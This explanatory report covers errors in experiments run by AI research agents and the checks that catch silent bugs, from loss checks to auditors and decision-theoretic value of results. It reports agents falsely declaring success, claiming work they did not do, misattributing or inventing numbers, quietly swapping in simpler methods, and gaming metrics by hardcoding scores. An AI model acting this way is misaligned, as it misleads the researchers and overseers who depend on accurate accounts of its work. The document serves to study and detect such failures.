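*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes how agents can end up running a different experiment from the one planned. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, wrote the code for four attempted research projects, three of which failed. One plan called for training a model of an environment and a search procedure that uses it. The program hit a time limit after 1% of the training steps, and the agent replaced the method with a simpler, standard one. The new code would have run, but it no longer tested the idea. The agents also falsely declared success. One result had an error of exactly zero because the program was predicting a dummy reward, a placeholder that contained no information.

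More recent agents finish the engineering more reliably, but can still draw false conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each. It completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both of its reports, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agent had rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that it had made up or picked by hand, and presented these weak negative results as findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

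The reviewers knew that an AI had written the reports, and two projects are too few to estimate an error rate. But the main weakness was in the design of the experiments, and searching for bugs would not reveal it.

### Reports that contradict the files

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. Often an agent's code had failed to run and the agent made up results instead. The 80% combines invented numbers with numbers from invalid experiments. The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and covered only ten tasks, which the researchers picked by hand from a collection of 201. The figure is useful as an early record but is not an estimate for current agents.

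*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that were current in early 2026. Each agent wrote 39 papers on topics in computer science. Two of the researchers checked every paper against its code and results. They counted a mismatch if the reported numbers differed from those in the files, the settings in the text differed from those in the code, or the paper described a component missing from the code.

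| Agent and model | Paper contradicts its files or code | Faulty or invented references | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The rates range from 5% to 77%, so an average for "AI agents" would not describe any of them. Part of the difference comes from how much each agent attempted. Codex planned about six experiments per paper and often presented its work as a pilot study, so it had less to misreport but also provided less evidence. Kimi Code planned 13 and could not complete them all. It sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run.

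Zhang and colleagues call these mismatches fabricated results, but their definition also covers real numbers in the wrong place and settings the agent described incorrectly. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an agent made something up.

Claude Code's papers looked better than they were. An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave them an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.59 for a sample of human papers that the ICLR conference had accepted and 5.34 for a sample that it had rejected. When the reviewers could also see the code and results, the average for Claude Code's papers fell by 0.85.

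### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a collaboration with scientists at US national laboratories, is the largest recent test of agents' reports. Each scientist supplied a published paper, an unpublished idea for a follow-up and a list of conditions the follow-up must meet to be good. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 papers, in fields ranging from quantum computing to materials science. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and only 21 passed an initial check of research integrity. The most common reasons for failing were that the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that did not match its own records.

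*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) reanalyzed these judgments. The integrity check applied about 18 criteria to each submission, and a submission that failed any one of them failed the check. Overall, 84% of submissions failed, but the agents failed only 20% of the criteria. The newest agents did much better than the rest.

| Model | Submissions that passed, out of 15 | Average share of integrity criteria met |
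|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% |

The agents most often failed the criteria that compare the paper with the work behind it. The described method did not match the code in 52% of the relevant checks, and the judge could not trace reported numbers to their source in 38%. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. Agents rarely failed the criteria for overt cheating, such as writing a desired result directly into the code (1%).

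Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand against the agents' files. Of these, 45 were not results but other values, such as settings. The files supported 158 of the remaining 211 and did not support the other 53. Of those 53, 47 were misattributed, meaning that they appeared in the files but not as the result the paper described. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

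Some of these mix-ups could reverse a conclusion. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992, a nearly perfect score, for its new method, but the number came from the baseline. Another gave 0.045 as a method's error when it was the standard deviation from a different run. A third reported that the resources needed for a quantum circuit had grown by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds that one step of the program had taken.

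The other six unsupported numbers did not appear in the files as results. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not establish that any of them was invented. Their results suggest that commentators who called the failures in *Into the Unknown* fabrication were mostly wrong about the cause, although the failures mislead the paper's readers whatever the cause.

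The hand-checked sample contained a disproportionate number of well-supported results. Correcting for this gives a rough estimate that a quarter to a third of the numerical results in the sampled papers lacked support. This is an average over agents that differ greatly, and the sample is too small to estimate each agent's rate reliably.

The number of submissions that pass also depends on the judge. The original judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the best-performing agent, so favoritism was a reasonable suspicion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same criteria. It passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed six. It also ranked OpenAI's agents first, ahead of those from its own developer, Anthropic, so favoritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. But the two judges disagreed enough that 21 out of 135 should be treated as a rough count.

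Checks of this kind can't find most silent bugs, because a paper still passes if its numbers match the results file, even when those numbers are wrong. Some of the 21 successful submissions may therefore have reached false conclusions, while a submission that failed because it reported ten seeds instead of nine may have reached a true one.

### Gaming the metric

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) measured how often agents obtain a score by illegitimate means. The study was published in August 2026 but tested models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The agents received the code and data of 48 published research projects and had to beat the score in each paper. Automated checks looked for signs of gaming, such as a score written directly into the code, a missing trained model or logs too short for real training.

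The results depended on the scaffold, the software that lets a language model plan its work and use tools. With a standard scaffold, the checks flagged 33% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 48% of its twelve-hour runs. For GPT-5, the rates were 11% and 9%. The researchers' own scaffold explores several solutions and goes back when one fails. With that scaffold, the checks flagged no runs by either model.

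It is too early to conclude that the new scaffold prevents gaming. Moukpe and colleagues did not test which of its features made the difference or measure how often their checks miss gaming or raise false alarms. The measured rate would also be zero if agents under the new scaffold gamed the metric in less recognizable ways that the checks missed.

By contrast, overt cheating was rare in *Into the Unknown*, and at least two differences could explain this. The agents there were newer, and their task was to write a sound paper rather than beat a particular number. No study has tested these two differences separately. A research team that tells its agent to improve a score is closer to the conditions in which gaming was common.

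### Which failures become rarer

If stronger agents make fewer errors of every kind, silent bugs may become rarer without special effort. Salunkhe and colleagues collected some evidence on this in RECLAIM, their test of whether agents can reproduce published results. They had a language model read the records of 400 attempts by four agents and label the main cause of each failure.

In 63 attempts, the agent rebuilt the paper's method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, in 38 it measured the wrong one of the authors' released items, and in nine it repeated a number from the authors' files. All 156 of these attempts could end with a plausible number. Only 68 failed obviously, because the agent never started an experiment, could not get the software to work or produced no number.

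Compared with the two weakest agents, the two strongest less often rebuilt a method without checking it, but they measured the wrong item just as often. This may be because better agents have learned to check the methods they rebuild, while an agent that loads the wrong file gets no sign of the mistake. For seven of the papers, the released files listed a different setting from the one in the text, which could mislead a careful person too.

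The improvement in checking was also limited. On papers with no released code, agents either ran the wrong experiment or failed to check their work in 12 to 18 of 33 attempts, depending on the agent.

Stronger agents may judge their own results better. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the four agents in RECLAIM, claimed 43 successful reproductions, but an independent audit found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest, claimed 19, and the audit found 27. However, these agents could recognize failure because they knew the number they were supposed to reach, and an agent doing original research has no such target.

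*Into the Unknown* found that newer models generally misreported less than their predecessors. OpenAI's agents went from six passes with GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Opus models went from none to four with Opus 5.5. The description of the method contradicted the code in none of the checks for GPT-6 Astra, 28% of those for Opus 5.5, and 56% to 84% of those for the six agents with no passes. However, Opus 5 met fewer of the integrity criteria than the older Opus 4.8.

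Skill at a task is a poor guide to how many defects an agent will avoid. In Foresight-SWE, Qwen3.8 Flash Next solved the most stated tasks (92%), but Claude Opus 5, which solved 78%, avoided more of the later defects. Nobody has repeated the test with models from late 2026, so it is unknown whether silent defects have declined along with misreporting.

### The missing comparison with people

No published study measures how often a coding error changes the conclusion of an experiment run by the best agents of late 2026. To measure this, experts would have to find and correct the errors in a representative sample of agents' experiments, run the corrected code and count the conclusions that change. That would be expensive, and the experts would miss some errors. Testing agents on questions with known answers would be cheaper, but such questions tend to be simpler than those in real research.

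A fair comparison would also need people to do the same tasks with the same time and computing power. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human attempts to compare with their agents' work, which is one reason they could not say why a faithful experiment did not reproduce the published number.

Error rates in published human papers are a poor baseline for judging agents. Those papers also often differ from their code, but they usually took months of work, and reviewers had rejected many weaker submissions. The studies of agents mostly counted every paper an agent wrote. A fairer comparison would be with researchers' first complete drafts, including those they later abandoned after finding a bug.

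## How silent bugs are caught and which ones survive

The detection rate, d, is the share of false results that someone catches before anyone acts on them. Suppose 20 of a team's 100 results are false and the team catches 12 of these in time. Its detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. The other eight false results make up the undetected error share, u = (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.2 × 0.4, or 8% of all results.

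Measuring d directly is hard because it requires counting the false results nobody caught. Most studies instead plant errors, or collect known ones, and report the share that a check flags. This share can be higher than d because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, many flagged bugs are harmless, and a flag only helps if somebody follows it up. It can also be lower than d because a false result may face several checks, and only one of them has to catch it.

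### Checks on the model and its training

The easiest check comes before training. An untrained model should give every possible answer about the same probability, which is 1/40 if there are 40 kinds of road sign. The usual loss for classification is then the natural logarithm of 40, or 3.69. If the first loss is much higher, the model is starting out by giving high probability to wrong answers. That is a reason to look for a bug but doesn't prove there is one, because some healthy models also start high. *torchtest2* found standard image models that start at two to six times the expected value.

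When a team continues training an existing model, it gets the expected loss from an earlier correct run. *Plumbline* describes a fault in the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The code swapped the rows and columns of some of the model's weight tables, but the tables were square, so their dimensions still looked right. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell normally, and the run passed the checks for stable training, which did not include the loss's value.

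A training run's first loss is computed before the weights change, so it can't reveal faults in how they are updated. *ATTUNE* (2026), an Amazon system in which an AI agent searches for settings that make training faster, compares each new run's first loss with that of the original run. In a test on 14 planted coding faults, this comparison caught all five in the calculation that turns inputs into predictions. For example, shifting the labels by one token raised the loss by more than 150%. The comparison missed the other nine faults, most of which affected only the later step that updates the weights.

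The next check is to train the model repeatedly on one small batch. A large network can memorize a few dozen examples, so the loss should fall almost to zero. *torchtest2* planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 standard models. Fitting a single batch exposed 24% of the faulty versions, while running one training step exposed 3%. Fitting a single batch worked well for faults that stop learning altogether, catching 89% of the cases in which the learning rate was zero. It caught none of the models that mixed information between examples, because those models can also memorize a batch.

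*torchtest2* can find that fault with a more specific check. It replaces one example in a batch and checks that the predictions for the others stay the same. This detected batch normalization in the wrong mode in all 42 models where the researcher had introduced that fault. It also found a naturally occurring bug in GCViT, an image model in the popular timm library. The model combined information from one photograph with parts of another, so its prediction for a photograph depended on which others were in the batch.

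### Shuffled labels and known answers

A researcher can test whether the evaluation is sound, which checks on the model can't show, by shuffling the labels at random and repeating the whole experiment. Shuffling removes any real relationship between inputs and labels, so the score should drop to chance. A higher score means that information about the test labels is reaching the model. This test works well for catching feature selection done on all the data. The textbook simulation with 5,000 random features was in effect a test of this kind, and it gave an error rate of 3% instead of 50%.

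Shuffling the labels can't reveal that an input would be unavailable in real use. Mechanical ventilation predicts admission to intensive care because the two are connected in the records, and shuffling removes that connection along with all the others.

A known-answer test with no effect applies the same logic to artificial data, such as the table of zeros that exposed the fault in the cancer microbiome study. In a known-answer test with a planted effect, the researcher builds an effect of known size into the data and checks that the experiment finds it. This can catch bugs that hide real effects, which shuffled labels cannot do. For example, a program that ignores its inputs would pass a test with shuffled labels because it scores at the level of guessing.

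Known-answer tests cover only the cases their writers think of. The road-sign team could have mirrored a photograph of a left arrow and checked that its label changed to "turn right", but anyone who thought of that test would probably have written the missing line. It therefore helps if someone other than the programmer writes the tests.

A check that never raises an alarm may itself be broken, so it needs a known-answer test too. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, *Plumbline* plants that fault in a copy of the data and accepts the check only if it catches the fault. In *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), a study of training in a compact number format, the researchers used a simpler method. They lowered one check's tolerance to a millionth and confirmed that the check then stopped the run.

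### Independent reimplementation

Another approach is to write the program a second time, without consulting the first version, and compare the results. *Plumbline* compares separate parts of training with official files, formulas or independently written code. These and other comparisons against a trusted reference first revealed 29 of the paper's 32 silent problems.

Even two correct programs differ slightly because of rounding, so *Plumbline* measures the normal variation in the gradients and raises an alarm only when a difference exceeds four times that amount. In tests on three models, runs with no known defect reached up to 3.44 times the normal variation, and the faulty runs that failed the check started at 4.35. The threshold separated the two groups narrowly, and a fault with a smaller effect would pass.

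Two programs can also agree because they share an error. The three analyses of civil war that seemed to confirm one another all used data with the same leak. Repeating a calculation on a different kind of processor is also a weak test because most of the code is shared. *Plumbline* mentions a study in which this method missed 30 of 31 silent bugs.

Rerunning the original code is an even weaker check. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 projects in which AI agents had written both the report and the code. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of those it did not do what the report described.

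### A leaky experiment that passes the checks

Suppose the road-sign photographs are frames from a car's video camera, with about ten frames of each physical sign. The code assigns frames to the training and test sets at random, so most test frames have near copies in the training set. The model scores 95% on the test set but would score 85% on physical signs it had never seen. The 40 kinds of sign are equally common, so guessing would score 2.5%. These figures and the results in the table are illustrative.

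| Check | Result | Reveals the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 3.69, as expected | No |
| Fitting a single batch | Loss falls almost to zero | No |
| Labels shuffled frame by frame | 2.5% | No |
| Labels shuffled sign by sign | Far above 2.5% | Yes |
| No effect: unrelated random images | 2.5% | No |
| Planted effect: a colored mark for each kind of sign | Almost 100% | No |
| New program, same split | 95% | No |
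| New program, new split by physical sign | 85% | Yes |

Nobody would expect the first two checks to find a leak. The clean results from the shuffled labels and the random images are more worrying, because those tests are meant to reveal scores that are too good. Both missed the leak because they removed the advantage the model got from similar frames. Shuffling labels frame by frame gives ten pictures of the same sign ten unrelated labels, so recognizing a sign from the training set no longer helps the model. The random images have no near copies.

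Shuffling the labels sign by sign keeps that similarity, because all frames of one sign get the same new label. But the team can only do this if it knows which frames show the same sign, and a team that had thought about this would probably have split the data correctly. The easiest way to find the leak is to test the model on new photographs from another town.

No single check catches every silent bug. Four silent faults reached a training run in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, which used three different checks. The second fault would have escaped without one of these checks, and the fourth would have escaped without another.

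### TrainCheck

People who write checks by hand have to know what to look for. TrainCheck, a University of Michigan tool described in *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), instead infers rules from training programs that are known to work, such as those in tutorials. It records what happens inside these programs, looks for relationships that always hold, called invariants, and then checks whether they hold in a new run. One invariant might be that two copies of the same weights stay identical.

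Their motivating case is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that was trained on 384 processors for three and a half months. According to the team's summary of the project, the loss curve looked healthy while copies of the same weights on different processors drifted apart. The loss is a poor guide to such bugs because it varies from step to step anyway. *TTrace* shows another buggy run in which both the loss and the size of the gradient stayed close to those of a correct run for many steps. A check that the copies of the weights match would flag the first difference, however normal the loss looked.

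The team reproduced 20 real silent errors, six from earlier research and 14 from developers' forums. TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training iteration (a single update of the weights). Methods that watch signals such as the loss caught two, according to Michigan Engineering's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close to it in the other eight. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

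TrainCheck also raised false alarms, though Michigan Engineering says their rate was low and they followed recognizable patterns that made them easy to dismiss. Some false alarms are inevitable with this approach, because a relationship that holds in every example may be a coincidence. If all the tutorials kept some setting constant, a correct program that varied it would trigger a false alarm.

TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 errors, but its detection rate in ordinary research could be much lower. People had already found and explained all 20, and most were in the software that runs the training, such as the code for communication between processors. Training on leaked test data breaks no rule of correct training, so TrainCheck could miss it. TrainCheck also needs examples without the bug to learn what normal behavior is. The faulty averaging of the loss was in so many programs that a tool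 could have learned it as normal.

### How well language models find errors in code

Language models can look for errors that no fixed rule describes, but the first systematic results were poor. In *Navigating Pitfalls*, Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini model write 20 short machine learning programs, made sure that each contained a common mistake, and asked four other models to list the problems. The best, GitHub Copilot with GPT-4, found half of the mistakes, and the others found 30% to 37%.

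The models did best on mistakes that introductory courses cover. On average, they detected a missing test set 80% of the time, but feature selection before the split only 3% of the time and records from the same person on both sides of the split 2% of the time. These models are now old, so the scores are only of historical interest. The study also used one program per mistake and did not count false alarms.

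A larger test, *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, June 2026), used 7,553 problems that users had reported with the published code of 1,149 machine learning papers. AI agents received each paper and a version of its code, but not the reports, and had to predict the problems without running anything.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, was allowed ten findings per paper and exactly identified 25.4% of the reported problems in ICLR 2026 papers. Including related findings that missed the precise fault raises the share to 58.1%. Many of the problems were missing files or crashes, so neither figure is a detection rate for silent bugs. Agents had more difficulty when the code ran to the end but its results disagreed with the paper, since such errors often leave no visible trace.

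The reported false positive rate of at most 3.5% measures only how often an agent reported a known problem in code where developers had already fixed it. The researchers separately checked 89 top-ranked findings that matched no user's report and found concrete evidence for all of them, so many unmatched findings were probably real problems that nobody had reported.

### How well they find errors in papers

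Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures, and no system flagged their absence. This is a serious weakness for finding silent bugs, because a paper with a leak usually omits how the code split the data rather than stating anything false.

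Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and some of those that matched no planted error may have been valid criticisms of the original text. It is also unclear how well the results apply to machine learning papers. The GPT-5 audit of AI papers described earlier caught 60% of planted mistakes, but the mistakes were different.

### How well they find errors with the run records

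Luo and colleagues found that their auditor's accuracy rose from 51% to 74% when it could see the code and logs. Shen and colleagues tested several auditors on their 96 agent-written projects, 28 of which people had already found to have code that contradicted the report. Their own system, ReAgent, first compares the code with each claim and then runs the experiments.

The published rates imply that ReAgent flagged 39 projects for such contradictions and was right about 23. Codex, using the same language model, flagged 66 and was right about 19. A third method, which only reads the files, flagged 94 of the 96 projects, including all 28 that had contradictions. A high detection rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms, which several of the studies above don't report.

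*DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026) describes two experiments with auditors. In one, a coding agent receives 50 claims from each of several research agents, along with those agents' files, and has to identify the claims that the researchers corrupted. The auditor is the same for every research agent, so the experiment can compare how easily errors can be found from different agents' records.

The other experiment tests whether an audit agent helps people. Eight machine learning researchers review the same agent-written paper, which contains 36 inserted errors. Four can use the audit agent, and the other four have the code but may not use any AI tools. This design can't separate the benefit of a specialized audit agent from that of an ordinary coding agent. The groups are also very small. If the audit agent made no difference, its four users would still have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top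 four places.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two independent auditors can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 30 real errors in a set of experiments, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors.

The second auditor found 18 of the first auditor's 30, or 60%. If that auditor is equally good at finding all the other errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, which must be 40. The general formula is

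estimated total = (first auditor's errors × second auditor's errors) / errors in common,

or 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Four errors therefore remain unseen. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If the auditors had found 15 errors in common, it would be 48 errors in total, including nine that neither had seen. With 20 in common, it would be 36, including two unseen. False alarms also distort the estimate because two auditors seldom report the same false error, so someone has to confirm each finding first.

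The main weakness is the assumption that the auditors find errors independently. If they find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the experiments contain another 20 errors that neither auditor can recognize. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60.

This effect was strong in Litvak's main comparison, where 11 systems each caught between 30 and 71 of 100 errors and all 11 missed the same seven. If their misses had been independent, the probability of all 11 missing a given error would have been the product of their individual miss rates, or about 0.00015, and the expected number of errors missed by all of them would have been about 0.015.

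Auditors with different strengths cause the opposite error. If one mostly finds coding mistakes and the other mostly finds statistical ones, their lists overlap little and the estimate of how many errors remain is too high. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which had language models look for 12 confirmed defects in a set of test tasks for AI agents, found that different models were better at different kinds of defect. Mixing auditors in this way helps find errors but makes the estimate less reliable. For an estimate, it is safer to use auditors with similar strengths and treat the result as a minimum, since they may all miss the same errors.

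### Why surviving bugs flatter the result

Researchers look harder for bugs when a result is disappointing than when it is pleasing, because a pleasing result seems to confirm that the code works. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 experiments each contain a bug, which makes the result look worse in 50 of them and better in the other 50. If researchers find the bug in 80% of the disappointing experiments but only 20% of the pleasing ones, 10 disappointing and 40 pleasing results still contain bugs. So 80% of the surviving bugs make results look better, even though the bugs were evenly split at first. The overall detection rate of 50% does not show this difference.

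Bugs that survive tend to support the conclusion the researchers hoped for. The welcome result can also be a low baseline score, as with the faulty baselines in language model training research.

Searching through many runs makes the problem much worse, even if nobody has a preference. Suppose that 2% of runs have a bug that raises the score by more than any real improvement could. If a team makes n independent runs and keeps the best, the run it keeps will have the bug whenever at least one of the n runs does. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 87% for 100 runs, compared with 2% for a run chosen at random.

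The last column of the table shows the case where checks catch 90% of the bugged runs and the team discards them, which leaves a bug rate of about 0.2%.

| Number of runs | Best run is bugged, no checks | Best run is bugged, 90% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

Trying ten times as many variants almost exactly cancels the benefit of catching 90% of the bugs. This matters for research agents, which can try hundreds of variants without anyone reading the code for each one.

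The calculation assumes that the bugs occur independently. If all 100 runs use one script, they either all have the bug or all lack it, and the probability remains 2%. For an agent that keeps rewriting parts of the same program, the probability is somewhere in between. Most bugs lower the score or raise it by less than the best real improvement does, so 2% could be too high a rate for bugs that raise the score enough to win a search. But a much lower rate can still cause trouble, as the table shows for 0.2%.

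The winning run is far more likely to have a bug than an average run, so it deserves the most thorough checks. If it fails, the team should apply the same checks to the runner-up. *ATTUNE* includes only one real case of this. In one of its searches for faster training, the fastest run divided the model among the processors in a way that the developers later listed as defective, so they reported the next fastest run instead. The system's automatic check could reject that division only once it was on the list. Checking the starting loss might not have revealed the defect either, since two other defects on the list changed that loss by 0.02% or less.

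## When an undetected false conclusion is worth less than nothing

When every check misses a bug, somebody may act on the false conclusion it produced, for example by adopting a method that doesn't work. The team would then have been better off without the experiment. Even a series of experiments whose results are mostly correct can do more harm than good, but only if acting on a false result is harmful enough and people trust the results more than they should.

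### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Some results are false.
2. Checks miss some of the false results.
3. People act on the results they accept.
4. Acting on a false result leaves people worse off than having no result.

A false result that nobody catches has negative value because people act on it. A crash or an error caught in time wastes only the work and computing power that went into the run. A team that assigns every failed experiment a value of zero therefore underestimates the harm from silent failures.

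There is little doubt that some results are false and that checks miss some of them. The other two premises are easier to dispute. Even if all four hold, a series of experiments has negative value only if the losses from false results exceed the gains from correct ones.

### The value of a result

Let p be the share of results that are correct. With a detection rate of d, the undetected error share is again u = (1 − p)(1 − d). If acting on a correct result gains V and acting on a false one loses L, the average value of a result is

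pV − uL

minus the cost of producing and checking it. Both V and L are measured against what people would have done without the result.

Suppose that 80% of results are correct, a correct result is worth V = 1, and an undetected false one loses L = 5, setting the cost aside. (All figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.) If the team catches half of its false results, the undetected share u is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the average value is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. If the same experiments are checked less well and the team catches only a tenth, u is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the average value is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1.

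The team breaks even when uL equals pV, or

u = pV / L.

The highest tolerable u here is 0.8 / 5 = 16%. Since 20% of the results are false, the team has to catch at least a fifth of the false ones. If we also subtract 0.1 per result for the work of producing and checking it, the highest tolerable u falls to 0.7 / 5 = 14%, and the team has to catch at least 30% of the false results.

In many situations the average value cannot become negative, no matter how careless the team is, because u cannot exceed 1 − p. The table shows how many times larger than V the loss L must be before the average value becomes negative.

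| Share of results that are correct | No false results caught | Half caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| 95% | 19 | 38 | 190 |

Many everyday losses are too small to meet these conditions. Researchers who chose Skip-gram because of the word2vec bug mostly wasted some computing time. A loss many times larger than the gain is more likely when a team spends months building on one result, or when a false result leads people to reject a much better option.

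The formula also omits the value lost when a check wrongly discards correct results. Discarding 5% of them lowers the average value by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so a check with many false alarms can remove more value than it adds.

### How often accepted results must be right

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a similar formula in the 19th century. As *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* explains, he multiplied the number of true positives by the profit from each, subtracted the number of false positives times the loss from each, and divided the result by the number of cases.

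Medical researchers use a version called net benefit to judge whether a model that predicts disease helps doctors decide whom to treat. Treating nobody scores zero. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model scores above zero only if the share of flagged patients who have the disease exceeds a threshold, which should reflect the harms and benefits of treatment.

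By the same reasoning, acting on the experimental results a team accepts produces a gain on average only if the share that is correct, p / (p + u), exceeds L / (V + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 5, this threshold is 5/6, or 83.3%. The team that catches half of its false results is above the threshold, since 88.9% of the results it accepts are correct. For the team that catches a tenth, the share is 81.6%, so acting on its accepted results produces a loss on average.

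*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes applying this rule to tests of language models. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would raise a model's expected score only if its confidence exceeded t. A penalty of five points corresponds to the same threshold of 5/6. Most of the popular benchmarks examined in the paper give no credit for admitting ignorance and no extra penalty for a mistake, so guessing is the best strategy. A laboratory that rewards finished experiments without penalizing false conclusions creates a similar incentive.

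### Good's theorem

A theorem in the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 paper *On the Principle of Total Evidence* seems to contradict this. According to the theorem, free information cannot lower an ideal reasoner's expected utility. Utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes.

The proof is short. Without the experiment, the reasoner picks the one action with the highest expected utility. With it, the reasoner can pick a different action for each possible result. One way to do so is to ignore the result and always take the action that looked best beforehand, which gives exactly the same expected utility as having no experiment. The reasoner departs from that plan only when some result makes another action look better, so the average can only stay the same or rise. In symbols, with e for the result,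 a for the action and U for utility,

Σ P(e) · max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max Σ P(e) · E[U(a) | e],

where each maximum is over the available actions. The right-hand side is the value of choosing one action for every result, which is what the reasoner would have to do without the experiment.

The theorem requires the information to cost nothing and the reasoner to update beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. It also assumes that obtaining the information changes nothing else. For instance, if a rival sees that a company has run a test and reacts, the company can end up worse off.

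In the earlier example, the theorem implies that an ideal reasoner would never accept an average value of −0.1. Such a reasoner would know that only 81.6% of the accepted results were correct, which is below the 83.3% needed to justify acting on them, and would stop doing so. The value would then be zero, minus the cost of the experiments. The team reaches −0.1 only if it keeps acting on the results anyway.

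The proof uses the reasoner's own probabilities, so the theorem guarantees only that an ideal reasoner will not expect to lose from free information. A team that misjudges how reliable its experiment is can still lose by relying on the result.

### A test with a hidden fault

Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of working, and a team that adopts it gains 10 if it works and loses 10 if it doesn't. Without a test, adopting it would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average, so the team would not adopt it and would get 0.

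The team has a test that gives a positive result for 90% of the ideas that work. It believes that the test also gives a positive result for 5% of those that don't. If it adopts the idea only after a positive result, it expects

0.3 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 = 2.7 − 0.35 = +2.35.

However, the code has a silent bug, such as a data leak that inflates the scores of new methods, and half of the ideas that don't work pass the test. The real value of following it is

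0.3 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.7 − 3.5 = −0.8.

After a positive result, the team believes the idea has an 89% chance of working, but the true chance is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or 44%. Someone who knew this would ignore the test, leave the idea alone and get 0. The bug makes the test useless, and the team takes a loss because it still trusts the result.

| True false positive rate | Value if the team believes it is 5% | Value if the team knows the true rate |
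|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.35 | +2.35 |
| 20% | +1.30 | +1.30 |
| 38.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.80 | 0 |

A team can trust a test too much and still benefit from it. At a false positive rate of 20%, the team underestimates the rate by a factor of four but still does better than it would without the test. The mistake does harm only above 38.6%, where the team should no longer adopt the idea after a positive result.

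A team rarely knows whether a given test has a bug. Suppose it correctly estimates that 20% of its tests have this one. Following a test is then worth 0.8 × 2.35 − 0.2 × 0.8 = +1.72 on average, so the team should follow it. When the test is faulty, the team will lose on average, even though its decision was reasonable. A check that always found the bug would add 0.16 per test if the team discarded the faulty tests, and 0.63 if it repaired them.

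A team can also lose by trusting its tests too little. If it wrongly assumed that all its tests were faulty, it would ignore them and give up 2.35 for every sound test.

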